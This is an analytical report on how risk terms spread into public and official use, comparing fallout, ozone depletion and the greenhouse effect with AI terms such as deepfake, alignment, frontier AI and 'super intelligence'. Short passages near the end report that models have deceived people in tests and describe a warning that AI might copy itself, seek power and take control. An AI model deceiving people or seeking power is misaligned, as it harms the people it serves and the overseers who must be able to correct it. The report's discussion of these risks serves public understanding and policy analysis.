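The greenhouse and ozone dates for public recognition come from polls, while the others rest on news coverage, which is weaker evidence. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), an article sceptical of the ozone scare, cites an unnamed poll in which 94 per cent of Americans had heard that the ozone layer was thinning. Many must have heard much earlier, since shoppers were giving up spray cans by 1975.

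"Deterrence" was hardly ever just a specialist term in nuclear affairs, since the earliest user Wilson reports was a senator speaking in Congress. "Nuclear winter" has appeared in official studies, including one by the Pentagon in 1985. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons mentions the environment and food security but doesn't use the phrase.

### Where the clock starts

Other dates are defensible, and some of them change the lag to official use enormously.

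| Term | Short lag | Long lag |
|---|---|---|
| fallout | 7 years, from the noun (1948) to the official report (1955) | 18 years, from the first measurements (1945) to the test ban (1963) |
| deterrence | 6 years, from McMahon's speech (1951) to the 1957 report | about a century, from the criminologists' noun (1850s) |
| greenhouse effect | 13 years, from the Charney report (1979) to the convention (1992) | 85 years, from Poynting's article (1907) |
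| pandemic preparedness | 7 years, from Henderson's biodefence centre (1998) to the 2005 rules | about 30 years, from the first influenza plans |
| ozone depletion | 4 years, from the first paper (1974) to the spray ban (1978) | 22 years, from the same paper to the end of CFC production in industrial countries (1996) |

Published lags vary for the same reason. *A warm weather warning*, in Times Higher Education, puts the time from first news of the ozone danger to a total ban at 17 years, five years fewer than the dates above give. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop, which would make the lag 36 years.

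The term "greenhouse effect" spread slowly mainly because specialists took so long to agree that the effect was dangerous. Governments signed a climate convention 13 years after the Charney report and the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. The comparison slightly favors the climate case, because its 13 years start from an official panel's report and the Protocol's start from two chemists' new theory. The Protocol was also much stronger. It required industrial countries to halve their use of named chemicals by a fixed date, whereas the convention set no binding limit on emissions.

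Five explanations might account for why some terms were faster than others. The entries below describe each term up to its first official use, or up to now if it has had none.

| Term | Trigger event with visible victims | Ready image or metaphor | Institution with a budget | Unit or threshold | Organised opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fallout | yes | yes | yes | yes | no, though officials played the danger down |
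| deterrence | no | yes | yes | partly | no |
| greenhouse effect | no, but a drought in 1988 | yes, a misleading one | yes | yes | yes, from 1989 |
| pandemic preparedness | yes | no | yes | partly | no |
| ozone depletion | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| nuclear winter | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| grey goo | no | yes | no | no | yes |

### Events and the attention they bring

A trigger event speeds up recognition of a term, but a term can spread without one. Only specialists used "fallout" for six years, and then it became an ordinary newspaper word within about a year of the Lucky Dragon's return. No other term was linked to such clear victims so early. But deterrence became central to American strategy without any nuclear attack to point to, and Americans gave up CFC sprays before anyone had measured serious ozone loss.

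An event can also draw attention to a danger that did not cause it. Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, finds that scientists' claims about warming drew little public attention until the drought of 1988 created a scare. Ungar argues that environmental claims succeed when they "piggyback" on dramatic events, and that audiences lose interest as the event recedes. The polls fit the claim about success better than the claim about lost interest, since recognition of the greenhouse effect kept rising after that summer. However, people can still remember a danger's name after losing interest in it.

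Anthony Downs, an economist, had already described how interest fades. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, calls the pattern the "issue-attention cycle":

1. A problem exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident of a quick solution.
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
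4. They become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes set up during the alarm usually survive.

Downs expected this cycle for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves. The cycle describes pandemic preparedness well, since budgets fell after 2009 while the international rules of 2005 stayed in force. It describes fallout less well, because Downs was writing about problems that lose public attention while still unsolved, and interest in fallout dropped after 1963 largely because the test ban had removed most of the strontium from milk.

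Environmental problems are a harder case for the theory. Downs predicted that concern about pollution would decline slowly, because pollution is visible, threatens almost everyone and can be blamed on a few villains. Resources for the Future's *Public opinion on the environment* goes further, reporting that concern about the environment grew from limited to nearly universal. Downs also allowed the stages to last any length of time, so almost any rise and fall in attention can count as a cycle. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, found that researchers had often observed such waves but had done little to specify or test the theory behind them.

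Neither Downs nor Ungar explains why the fishing boat mattered so much more to the press than the Marshall Islanders, who received fallout from the same explosion. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) offers a way to describe the difference. In its framework, news of a danger passes through "stations", such as scientists, agencies, journalists, activists and friends, and each can strengthen or weaken it. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor will probably kill nobody, but it led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power around the world. Radon gas in houses is a serious hazard that gets little attention. In these terms, the Atomic Energy Commission weakened the news from the islands and the Japanese press strengthened the news from the boat.

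Amplification can start among experts, before they report a risk. Kasperson and colleagues describe how the Environmental Protection Agency, assessing a pesticide in 1984, concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was worried about them, although its staff knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. The Atomic Energy Commission had done the reverse in 1955, when it reported the average American's dose from the tests but not the much higher dose in St. George.

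Kasperson's *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (2012) treats such radiation as an especially clear case of strong public concern over risks that experts judge minor. But calling a response "amplified" requires a standard to compare it with, and Kasperson and colleagues left no such standard when they wrote that there is no "true" risk separate from a socially distorted one. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* similarly objects that it has never been clear whether the coverage or the risk itself is supposed to be out of proportion. The social amplification framework is useful for tracing who passed on a warning, but it can't predict which warnings will spread. In 1988 its creators called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever have predictive power.

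### Why some events lead nowhere

After four years of interviewing people in Washington about health and transport policy, the political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposals and the political mood develop largely separately. Occasionally the three line up and open a "policy window", which usually closes too soon for anyone to write a new proposal. The theory therefore predicts that a term will enter policy quickly if its supporters have prepared a remedy before the trigger event.

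American smallpox policy fits this prediction. The organisers of Dark Winter had warned of a vaccine shortage for months before the anthrax letters arrived, and the government then bought millions of doses. In 1988 the remedies for global warming were new and expensive, and governments agreed that year to set up a scientific panel. Sagan did propose deep cuts in warheads in 1983, but the Reagan administration was building up its arsenal.

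Historians usually identify policy windows after a policy has passed. A fair test of the idea would require listing open windows in advance and counting how often no policy followed.

### Images that help and images that mislead

Metaphors were common among slow terms as well as fast ones. "Greenhouse effect" was a metaphor from the start but stayed obscure for eighty years. Grey goo was probably the most vivid of the seven images, and no government has made a rule about it. A good image seems to spread a warning quickly only once people have some reason to believe the warning.

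A term may catch on faster when its image comes from something people already know. Ungar (2000), in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, argues that the ozone hole encouraged people to learn some science because it fitted "bridging metaphors" from popular culture and seemed an immediate danger with consequences for daily life. Ungar argues that climate change met neither condition and was left in a "public limbo". Vice's *Finding the right metaphor for apocalypse* explains the main metaphor, an ozone "shield" like the one around a spaceship in *Star Trek*, which leaves everyone inside exposed when it fails.

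Susan Solomon, a chemist who helped explain the Antarctic hole, gives a plainer reason in Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*: people understood that ozone loss would mean more skin cancer. The dates suggest that this everyday danger mattered more than the shield, at least in the 1970s, because Americans turned against spray cans ten years before anybody spoke of a hole, when they linked a can in the bathroom to cancer. The hole and the shield may have mattered more after 1985.

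The ozone image also spread a mistaken idea about climate change, that extra sunlight comes through the hole and heats the air. According to Mètode's *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, about eight in ten people in Spain think the hole is a key cause of climate change. British newspapers did not make that claim, but many British people also chose the ozone hole from a list of possible causes. The Open University found that four in ten newspaper articles on climate change mentioned greenhouse gases, but few explained how they work. Readers apparently turned instead to the atmospheric problem they could picture. The ozone image became widely recognized, but it made the greenhouse effect a less usable concept.

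### Institutions, and experts who agree

All five terms that reached official use had the backing of an institution with money, while nuclear winter and grey goo did not. This explanation fits the cases most neatly, but partly by definition, because agencies with budgets write most of the documents that count as official use. It is more useful for understanding why nuclear winter failed. NASA employed three of the TTAPS scientists, but no agency took responsibility for the subject, so nobody's job depended on continuing the work after the campaign ended.

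*Introduction*, by the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), opens a journal issue on how experts gain influence over governments. It defines an "epistemic community" as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Governments facing a technical problem may not know their own interests, so they ask such experts to interpret it. Experts who then take posts in ministries and international bodies make their interpretation permanent.

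Haas's theory predicts fast uptake when experts agree and hold official posts, and slow uptake when they disagree. Henderson's career fits, since he moved between disease eradication, biodefence and government. The failure of "grey goo" also fits, since Drexler and Smalley disagreed about basic chemistry. Climate change fits less well. The IPCC is one of the largest expert bodies ever assembled, and its members have agreed on the main points since the 1990s, but emissions kept rising.

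Haas's answer was that power limits what experts can do. In the same journal issue, G. John Ikenberry found that agreement among British and American economists after the Second World War mattered only on questions away from the main political fights. Chemicals for spray cans were that kind of question, unlike coal and oil.

### A number that governments can act on

Ozone depletion had the best measurements. A normal column of ozone is about 300 Dobson units, and NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, reported that the lowest values over Antarctica each spring had been around 100 since the early 1990s. Anyone could check whether the Montreal Protocol was working, and scientists did so routinely. NOAA lists international assessments in 1989, 1991, 1994 and 1998, and changes strengthening the Protocol in 1990, 1992, 1997 and 1999, usually within a year or two of the latest assessment.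 A 1986 assessment had already identified chemicals other than the two best-known CFCs that could damage ozone.

A number did much less to spread the term "greenhouse effect". Arrhenius published a formula for warming in 1896, before the term existed, and it attracted almost no public interest. The 2 °C limit and the carbon budget came only after most people had heard of the danger. A measurement seems to affect what governments can promise one another but to have little effect on how fast the public learns a word. Nuclear winter and grey goo lacked even that advantage, because their supporters could only calculate the danger, not measure it. All five terms with official use had some unit or scale, so having a unit and having an institution explain the record about equally well, and seven cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

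### What opposition can and cannot explain

Fossil fuel companies organised against climate policy only after 1988, so they did not cause the eighty-year delay. Their campaign and that of conservative think tanks better explain why recognition led to so little action afterwards. *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem* (McCright and Dunlap, 2000) analysed documents that conservative think tanks published between 1990 and 1997 and found three claims: the evidence for warming was weak, warming would be beneficial, and the proposed remedies would do more harm than good. Together these claims deny the sign of the danger, its size and the action to take, which are three of the four parts of a usable concept.

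Kourany and Carrier (2020), in *Science and the Production of Ignorance*, summarise the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's finding that one small group of politically conservative scientists worked to delay public recognition of acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Governments acted on ozone anyway. DuPont expected to sell substitutes, while most oil companies had nothing comparable to sell. The cost of the remedy to the opponents probably mattered more than their number.

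### How arms-control ideas reached Moscow

Emanuel Adler tested the theory of epistemic communities on a case where experts had to persuade a hostile government as well as their own. *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) follows American ideas about nuclear weapons from researchers to the American government, then to the Soviet Union and into the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Nobody had fought a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders could only use theories and models to predict what one would be like. In Adler's account, this gave unusual influence to the people who built the models.

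The arms control group formed in the late 1950s around Harvard, MIT and RAND, and included Schelling and several physicists. Many of them met at a summer study near Boston in 1960. The next year Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which gave the term a new meaning: cooperation between enemies to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for. Disarmament aimed to remove weapons, whereas a treaty under this definition might even leave both sides with more of the safer kinds. Adler found that the group was several factions held together largely by opposition to common rivals, so experts may not need to agree on everything to be influential.

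Their most surprising conclusion was that banning most missile defences would help both countries, although it would leave their people exposed. If one country defended its cities against missiles, the other would fear losing its ability to retaliate and would build more missiles to get through. Both would spend more and be no safer.

The ideas then spread, first into the American government and then to the Soviet Union. The electrical engineer Jerome Wiesner became Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, and others from the group took posts in the Pentagon. American scientists also argued their case to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings on nuclear dangers that began in 1957, and in a smaller joint study group during the 1960s. In June 1967 McNamara put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it, saying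 that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not. Five years later his government signed the treaty, whose preamble contains almost exactly the American argument that limiting missile defences would help curb the race in offensive arms.

The change between 1967 and 1972 is the best evidence for Adler's account, but other things also changed. The Senate approved an American missile defence system in 1969 by a single vote, and Soviet leaders had reason to stop it before American engineers got ahead. The treaty also let them keep the system they were already building around Moscow. American leaders had other reasons for wanting arms control, including the dangerous standoff over Germany.

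If the Soviet leaders had been persuaded, their military writing should have changed before the treaty, but Boylan and colleagues found no sign that it did. Soviet leaders who were only bargaining would be expected to limit whatever the Americans were ahead in, which fits the treaty rather well. But bargaining doesn't explain why the two governments chose to limit defences, an odd choice when they might have started with missiles. Adler explains this choice by arguing that the American government adopted the experts' ideas as its basis for negotiation, and that those ideas became the seed of the agreement. The evidence for this narrower claim is good.

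### Did concepts shape policy, or did interests choose the concepts?

People who think that concepts shape policy can point to government decisions that would make little sense without them, such as a treaty that limits a country's own defences against enemy missiles, the 1983 rule that American agencies should estimate a risk before deciding what to do about it, and carbon budgets. They can also point to governments that acted against their first preferences. Eisenhower did not at first favour halting nuclear tests, but protest at home and abroad over fallout helped push his administration into talks about it.

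The opposing argument is that governments and companies choose whichever concept suits them. Reagan used nuclear winter to argue for missile defence, while Sagan used it to argue for disarmament. American officials protected their bombers before Schelling explained why doing so would make deterrence stable. Luntz recommended "climate change" because it sounded milder than "global warming". If one concept can support opposite policies, and a policy can come before the concept that justifies it, the concept may have little influence on policy.

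The ozone case is the best test of whether a new concept changed policy, because nobody had an interest in restricting spray cans before 1974. There was no visible damage, no rival industry campaigning for a ban and no earlier policy that needed justifying. Molina and Rowland's theory gave shoppers and then regulators their first reason to act, and the ban followed four years later, so in this case the concept did cause the policy. How far the policy went then depended on cost, and rules for refrigerators came only once DuPont expected to profit from them.

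Haas similarly concluded from the studies in the same journal issue that experts influence the form of a policy, but that how far governments follow them depends heavily on who has power. Adler and Haas add in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, the Spanish version of their concluding article, that new forms of cooperation may depend on states using their power to support the experts' ideas. Deterrence fits this pattern too, since the concept of a secure second strike did not settle how large the force should be.

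### Seven cases, mostly American

Seven cases are few for testing five explanations. The five terms that reached official use were also the five that had an institution with a budget. If official use and having such an institution were unrelated, the two groups would still match exactly by chance one time in 21. Testing five explanations instead of one raises the chance of at least one such match to as much as 24 per cent.

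Hindsight also makes the match look stronger. Anyone judging whether an image was "ready" or an event had "visible victims" already knows which terms succeeded. A drought now seems an obvious trigger event for the greenhouse effect, even though earlier droughts had not served as one. The table also contains only terms that became famous, including nuclear winter and grey goo, which never reached treaties.

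The evidence is also mostly American. The polls are American, Downs and Kingdon based their theories on observing Washington, and Adler's article is about ideas that spread from the United States. This makes it hard to see the effect of causes that did not vary within the country. Wardle, Kerr and McElroy, the editors of a Canadian review of ozone science, report that governments reacted very differently to the same ozone warnings, and most strongly where the news media were interested and environmental movements were vocal. The United States had both throughout the 1970s and 1980s, so American evidence alone could not show how much they mattered.

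## Which AI risk terms are already in public and official use?

"Deepfake" went from an internet forum into law in two years, faster than any of the seven older terms. Other AI risk terms took from a few months to several decades, and some changed meaning in that time.

| Term | First use in its present sense | First major official use | Lag to official use |
|---|---|---|---|
| superintelligence | 1998 | 2026, US executive order, in a different sense | 28 years |
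| existential risk | 2002 | 2022, US law on catastrophic risks | 20 years |
| alignment | 2014 | 2023, Bletchley Declaration | 9 years |
| deepfake | 2017 | 2019, Texas and US federal law | 2 years |
| structural risk | 2019 | none under that name | none so far |
| frontier AI | 2023 | 2023, Bletchley Declaration | months |

### Deepfakes

In late 2017 an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which software had put famous actresses' faces onto other women's bodies. The journalist Samantha Cole reported on them that December, and people soon used the name for any realistic video, picture or recording of something that never happened. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe 2019) still put the word in quotation marks and explained it, as the New York Times had done with "fall-out" in the spring of 1954.

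By the end of 2019, Texas had made it a crime to publish a "deep fake video" in the month before an election to influence the result. Congress had also used the word in a defence law, asking the intelligence agencies to report on foreign use of deepfakes and setting up a prize for detecting them.

Anyone could watch a deepfake and see who the victim was, and legislators could adapt existing offences such as fraud and harassment without first agreeing about the future of AI. They did not always need the word "deepfake" either. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, covers deepfakes under the name "digital forgery".

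### From the "ultraintelligent machine" to superintelligence

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, a former Bletchley Park codebreaker, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

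The concept was therefore associated with danger from the start, but its usual name came later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "superintelligence" in a 1998 paper as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to general readers, helped by Elon Musk, who recommended it on Twitter and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

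Technology companies then adopted "superintelligence" as a name for something they wanted to build. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started a company called Safe Superintelligence, and in 2025 Meta gathered its AI researchers into Meta Superintelligence Labs. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Both the companies and the campaigners still used the word roughly as Bostrom had.

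### Existential risk

Bostrom also introduced "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. He defined it as a risk that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. His examples included a badly programmed superintelligence, but also nuclear war, engineered diseases and runaway nanotechnology.

The term "existential risk" entered American law in December 2022, when an act on global catastrophic risks defined it as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Bostrom's definition is broader and would also include a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

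The best-known warning about existential risk from AI came five months later and did not use the term. In a 22-word statement on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, asked governments to give the risk of "extinction from AI" the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and technology leaders signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI (Jason Blazakis, *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*, Talking Points Memo, 2026). The statement made the danger easier to grasp by comparing it with two that governments already had plans for. "Extinction" is also a plainer word than "existential", which politicians use for almost any serious threat. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) describes President Trump as framing the race to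 beat China as "existential", a sense in which the danger is that a rival wins.

### Alignment and frontier AI

"Alignment" means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described the problem by 1960, when he warned that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted. Researchers began calling it "alignment" around 2014, at first mostly when discussing systems more intelligent than people. After chatbots became popular, companies also used the word for training a model to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. A company can succeed at that without solving the original problem, so its claim that a model is "aligned" may be true in the later sense but unproven in the original one.

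Public use of the term "alignment" is nearly impossible to count, because a search for the word also finds text about car wheels and political parties. Its official use is easier to date. On 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The EU's 2024 AI Act repeats those words in its preamble.

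The same declaration established "frontier AI", which reached official use by far the fastest of the six terms. Researchers and companies had begun using it in policy papers only that year. In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum, and by September the British government had a Frontier AI Taskforce. The term probably spread so quickly because the organizations promoting it already had money and access to officials. They also had no hostile specialists to persuade, since "frontier AI" names a group of products without specifying what is dangerous about them.

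The Bletchley Declaration defined frontier AI as, roughly, models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Under that definition a model drops out of the category when better ones appear, although it is no safer than before. Lawmakers have looked for a fixed threshold instead. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about

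10²⁶ / (10⁴ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days

to do that much work. The number is easy to check but measures effort, not danger, and researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. In June 2026 the federal government chose to test ability. Under a voluntary framework, the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Secrecy makes the test harder for companies to cheat on, but outsiders cannot use it to identify a frontier model for themselves.

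### Structural risk, a term that stayed among specialists

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a "structural perspective" because they thought the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents was incomplete. Technology that works as intended and that nobody misuses can still make harm more likely by changing the circumstances in which people make decisions. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped start the First World War, but others disagree. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that if AI made submarines and missiles easier to track, a government might fear losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack and be tempted to attack first.

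They also applied the idea to a fatal 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car hit a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared jerky stops would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. Looking only for a technical fault would miss the pressure on the engineers.

"Structural risk" is a useful idea, but the phrase has hardly left research papers. No single event illustrates it, nobody is clearly to blame, and the remedies are agreements among competitors. Much of the concept reached governments under another name. Bengio led the first *International AI Safety Report* for a group of governments after the Bletchley summit. Published in January 2025, it divided risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks". The last group included effects on jobs, privacy and market concentration, which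 Zwetsloot and Dafoe had called structural.

### What polls measure

Pollsters have mostly asked about AI in general or described a danger in the question, so their polls give little direct evidence about who knows AI risk terms. The Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that 95 per cent of American adults had heard at least a little about AI, and 47 per cent had heard a lot.

In a 2023 Pew quiz, 42 per cent of Americans picked the correct definition of "deepfake" and half were unsure. Early in 2025 iProov, a company that sells identity checks, found that 22 per cent of 2,000 British and American consumers had never heard of deepfakes. Although most had heard the word, only 0.1 per cent correctly sorted every real and fake item that iProov showed them. The company has a commercial interest in that finding, but it fits the general experience that fakes have become very hard to spot.

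The evidence on superintelligence is about public attitudes. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64 per cent thought companies should not develop superhuman AI until it was provably safe and controllable, or should never develop it, while 5 per cent wanted it as fast as possible. The survey does not show that respondents knew the word, because they were reacting to a description they had just read. In a YouGov poll in June 2025, 43 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, though people can evidently worry about an existential risk without having heard the term.

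In September 2026 Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his own social network, what to call AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". But Trump ran several such polls, and according to Walker "superior intelligence" won at least one. Neither result is strong evidence of what the public prefers, because the voters were self-selected.

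### September 2026: a speech, a bill and an order

The Trump administration still used the ordinary name that summer. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by praising American leadership in "Artificial Intelligence (AI)". By September people were protesting against data centres and worrying about their jobs, and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned that they did not fully understand the systems they were building. Trump called such warnings a hoax.

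On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake and it is not fake". He said American documents would call it "super intelligence" from then on, and he hoped the world's would too. He promised to "encourage it, not rein it in", and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. He also compared people who warned about AI with people who warned about global warming, and repeated the false story that climate campaigners had stopped using the term "global warming" because the planet was cooling.

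The next day Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who leads the progressive Democrats in the House, presented a bill to ban superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes its main parts:

- The ban covers AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity.
- It also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify their own functions.
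- A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules, and companies would have to pause work on advanced AI until it had done so.
- After that, companies would submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it.

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. The "precursor" clause could still apply widely, because researchers have already seen existing models deceive people in tests. The bill's effect would depend on how much deception the new department required before applying the clause. Some people in the technology industry objected to a compulsory pause in one country without an international agreement. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants stronger safeguards, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

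On 26 September, China's foreign ministry said it "respects" Trump's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence" and "attaches importance" to the new term (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026). The reply was polite but did not commit China to using the term.

On 29 September 2026, after meeting technology executives at the White House, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026; Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). It requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The order gives the new term the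 existing federal legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people.

### Did the new definition appear?

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" for Congress. The proposal was also to cover possible changes to laws that mention AI (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The deadline was 28 November, and no proposal appears to have become public by 6 December. Kratsios may have submitted one privately, since he had to send it to the president, not publish it. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the borrowed definition of the term.

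The name "Super Intelligence" spread without a new definition. In early October Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Later that month he called people who refused the new term "THE ENEMY!" Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported on 29 November that he intended to make the term compulsory in the United States (*Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US*, 2026). The order binds only the executive branch, and constitutional free speech protections would make a wider rule very hard to enforce.

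Agencies have mostly complied, but unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that calls its subject the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. In an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence for science", half of the 12 Office of Science projects listed have "AI" in their names.

### Why this is drift

Before September 2026, "superintelligence" referred to a possible future system, but federal documents now use nearly the same word for all existing AI systems.

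| System | Bostrom's sense | Sanders–Casar bill | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| a spam filter | no | no | yes |
| the best language models of 2026 | generally no | no, though the ban may cover some as "precursors" | yes |
| a future system that outthinks the best people in nearly every field | yes | yes | yes |

People now use "superintelligence" to mean different things. Trump promised to encourage super intelligence and Sanders proposed to ban superintelligence, but they may disagree less than these statements suggest. Sanders did not want to ban ordinary AI such as spam filters, and Walker could not establish whether Trump meant to invoke the older concept of machines that outthink everyone. The word "fallout" caused similar confusion in 1957, when it covered both lethal ash and traces of strontium in milk.

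The word therefore came into official use on the date of the order, while the older concept has so far reached only bills. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already put a definition of "artificial superintelligence" into a bill on testing advanced AI. Sanders's office used the same phrase in the title of its press release a year later. The longer phrase keeps the two meanings apart. Spelling also does so to some extent, because the government writes two capitalised words and the industry usually writes one, but neither difference helps a listener.

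The meaning of "superintelligence" has not yet fully shifted. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently used the word in its older sense when he warned that people could hardly keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than themselves. Representative Ted Lieu promised in December that Congress would use "SI" only for a model that is near or past "the high bar of super intelligence", not for AI in general. A future president could also revoke the order in a day.

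### The administration's reasons and the objections

The order argues that today's technology far exceeds what people had in mind when they coined "artificial intelligence". The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds, in Stanciuc's summary, that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking. The computer scientist John McCarthy chose that name in 1955 for a proposed summer workshop, and it was never a precise description. The argument is reasonable for the strongest models, which the order calls "frontier systems", but the order applies the new name to every system covered by the old definition, including many unremarkable ones.

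Critics object to the term "super intelligence" for different reasons. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, points out that it was already a term of art. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts call it more aspirational than accurate. Lawyers mostly worry about having two vocabularies. Dickey expects companies to meet "SI" in federal documents while state laws, contracts and their own policies still say "AI", and Wiley Rein notes that international technical standards also use the old term. On 30 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government does.

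Blazakis objects on political grounds. Optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen expect increasingly powerful AI to bring abundance, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Blazakis thinks a president who adopts the word as a compliment is taking part in that dispute. The timing supports him, since Trump began looking for a new name while public distrust of AI was growing and his advisers feared it would cost Republicans votes in the midterm elections. That does not prove Trump intended to hide the danger. He said on 4 December that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

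### How Chinese officials name the same dangers

The Chinese term for artificial intelligence is *rengong zhineng*. *Rengong* means made or done by people, as in an artificial lake, and the everyday word for "fake" is *jia*. Trump's complaint about "artificial" is therefore much weaker for the Chinese term, and Chinese officials had no similar reason to change the name.

Chinese officials' central phrase is that AI must remain "always under human control". A government expert committee used it in ethical guidelines published in September 2021, and it appeared again in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023. The Chinese account of Trump and Xi Jinping's talks in Shenzhen in November 2026 also used it. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports this, along with Trump's statement that the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails".

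The phrase is easy to agree with because it can mean several things. It may mean that a person must approve the use of a weapon. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement that way, although Voice of America found no such promise in the written statements released after the talks. It may also mean that people must always be able to stop or correct an advanced system, which is close to what Good wanted in 1965. Chinese industrial policy also uses "controllable" (*kekong*) in the phrase "independent and controllable", which describes technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off.

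*Anquan* is similarly broad, because Chinese uses one word for both safety and security. An official document on AI *anquan* may be about accidents, hackers or political stability, and a translator has to choose between the two English words. Some texts are specific enough to make the meaning clear. In a safety framework published in September 2024, a Chinese standards committee warned that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. English-speaking specialists would call this loss of control.

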